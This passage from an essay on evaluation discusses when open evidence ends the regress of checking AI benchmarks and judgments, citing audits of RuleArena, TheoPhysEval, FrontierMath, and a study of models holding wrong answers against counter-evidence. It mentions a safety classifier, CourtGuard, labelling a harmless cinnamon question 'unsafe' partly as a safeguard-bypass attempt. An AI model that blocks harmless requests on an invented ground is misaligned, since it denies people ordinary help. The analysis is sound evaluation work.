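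A common reply to the regress is that checking can stop once the evidence is open to inspection and anyone may challenge it. Hoehrmann's phrase suggests this can work because each step may be easier than the one before, until what remains is trivial. Others can then confirm an error without having to trust the person who found it. Finding that RuleArena's program omitted a line of the tax form took an audit, but anyone can confirm the omission with the form and a subtraction. Similarly, the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* could verify a correction to their own calculation far more easily than they could redo the whole problem.

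The *CourtGuard* table also passes this test, though unintentionally. Its justification for the cinnamon verdict cites both the clause on false information and a ban on prompts that try to bypass safeguards. A question about cinnamon plainly doesn't try to bypass safeguards. Because the reasons are printed, a reader can reject the second reason and still accept the verdict. If the software had returned only "unsafe", the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

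The reply is weaker when people agree on the evidence but disagree about what follows from it. *Taxi* (2026) describes AI agents that investigate possible security flaws in software. On one finding, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and searched for the same pattern. One concluded that a database volume with unrestricted access was a vulnerability, and the other that it was a false alarm. Publishing the files would not settle this. Somebody has to decide what counts as a vulnerability in that system, probably whoever is responsible for it. An authority of this kind has to settle disputes over policy, as happens at RISC-V International, where a committee clarifies unclear sentences in the manual. Open evidence still helps, because others can see what the authority decided and whether it has applied the decision consistently.

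A right to challenge also achieves little if the challenges fail. *Unanimously Wrong* tested this on AI models by taking answers on which all eight attempts had agreed, looking up evidence against them, and asking the model again with that evidence in view. Right answers changed in 3% to 6% of cases, and wrong ones in 14% to 27%. A challenge therefore helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change. People may do better, though FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have missed most of its errors. Even when evidence is open to inspection, a specialist may need days to inspect it.

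Some answer keys can't be open. Later models may learn a published key in training, and the key to a test of dangerous knowledge may itself be dangerous. The maintainers can show such a key to a few outside experts, or publish it once they retire the test. Until the key is published, anyone who relies on the score has to trust a small group of reviewers, and can fairly ask how many items those reviewers solved before they looked at the key.
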